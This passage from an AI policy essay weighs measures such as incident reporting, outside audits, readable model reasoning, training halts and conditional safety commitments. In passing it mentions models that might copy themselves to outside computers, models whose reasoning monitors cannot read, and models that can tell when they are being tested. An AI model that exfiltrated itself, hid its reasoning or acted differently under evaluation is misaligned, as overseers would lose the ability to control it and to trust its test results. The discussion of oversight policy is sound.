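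Evidence about legislation is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where in 2024 the governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who see the same bill as a sign that speculative threats are steering American policy. The outcome supports Swoboda and colleagues, since only the present harms got laws. But nobody knows whether the legislature would have done more about discrimination or surveillance if it had not spent time on the vetoed bill.

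Reducing present harms can still conflict with preventing extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent it, so a small team may have to choose between the two. Campaigners face less of a conflict. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who worry mainly about extinction might win more support for regulation by talking about present harms.

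### What is worth doing whatever the date

People who disagree about how soon AI will transform the world already agree on several measures. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) in the magazine Asterisk with three members of the AI Futures Project, who expect that transformation within a decade. They all support openness by developers, independent audits and better ways for governments to track AI. They would also keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Ng asked the Senate for some of the same things, including more money for government agencies to study AI risks and a legal duty of transparency for the largest platforms.

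Incident reporting is useful whichever view is right. It would give Hanson the details about real systems that he wants, and might reveal a dangerous agent before it did something worse. It would also help with systems already in use. If the tribunal had published its Robodebt decisions, other people with the same problem could have learned from them. Outside testing has similar advantages, since an independent auditor could have found Robodebt's fault quickly.

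| Measure | If the danger is decades away | If it is a few years away | For the systems people already live under | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Build a record of real failures | May expose a dangerous agent in time | Show when one fault affects many people | Staff time, and details that could help attackers |
| Testing by outsiders | Trains testers and improves their methods | Checks what companies say about their own models | Can catch faulty rules before they spread | Fees, and access to company secrets |
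| Keeping models' reasoning readable | Preserves a safeguard that might be hard to recover | Helps monitors catch trouble | Gives some help in checking AI decisions | Rules out designs that might work better |
| A halt to training | Mostly postpones benefits | Gives researchers time to make AI safer | Does little, because the software already exists | Lost benefits, and an advantage for anyone who continues |

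By waiting, people could lose, for example, the ability to read an AI's reasoning. If developers switch to designs that reason without words, they may be reluctant to switch back. Ord thinks AI's largest effects are probably a decade away, but in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) he calls for an immediate ban on AI reasoning that people can't monitor.

A halt to training is different because it is worth much more if the danger is near. If dangerous systems are 30 years away, a one-year halt now might delay them by a year but would achieve little else, because researchers would not yet have the systems they need to study. Amodei made this point about a pause in 2023. But it can be worth preparing for a halt long before anyone wants one, because reliable ways to check that other countries had stopped could take years to develop.

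Companies can also make expensive measures conditional. A press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency, describes "if-then" safety commitments as one of the practical approaches in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. For example, a company might promise that if a model proves able to copy itself to outside computers, it will stop training until it can prevent this. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever be able to do so should expect the promise to cost very little, while someone who fears it gets a safeguard. But in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt, so a voluntary commitment may not last until keeping it becomes expensive. A law could make the promise binding, though it would still depend on tests, and models can increasingly tell when they are being tested.
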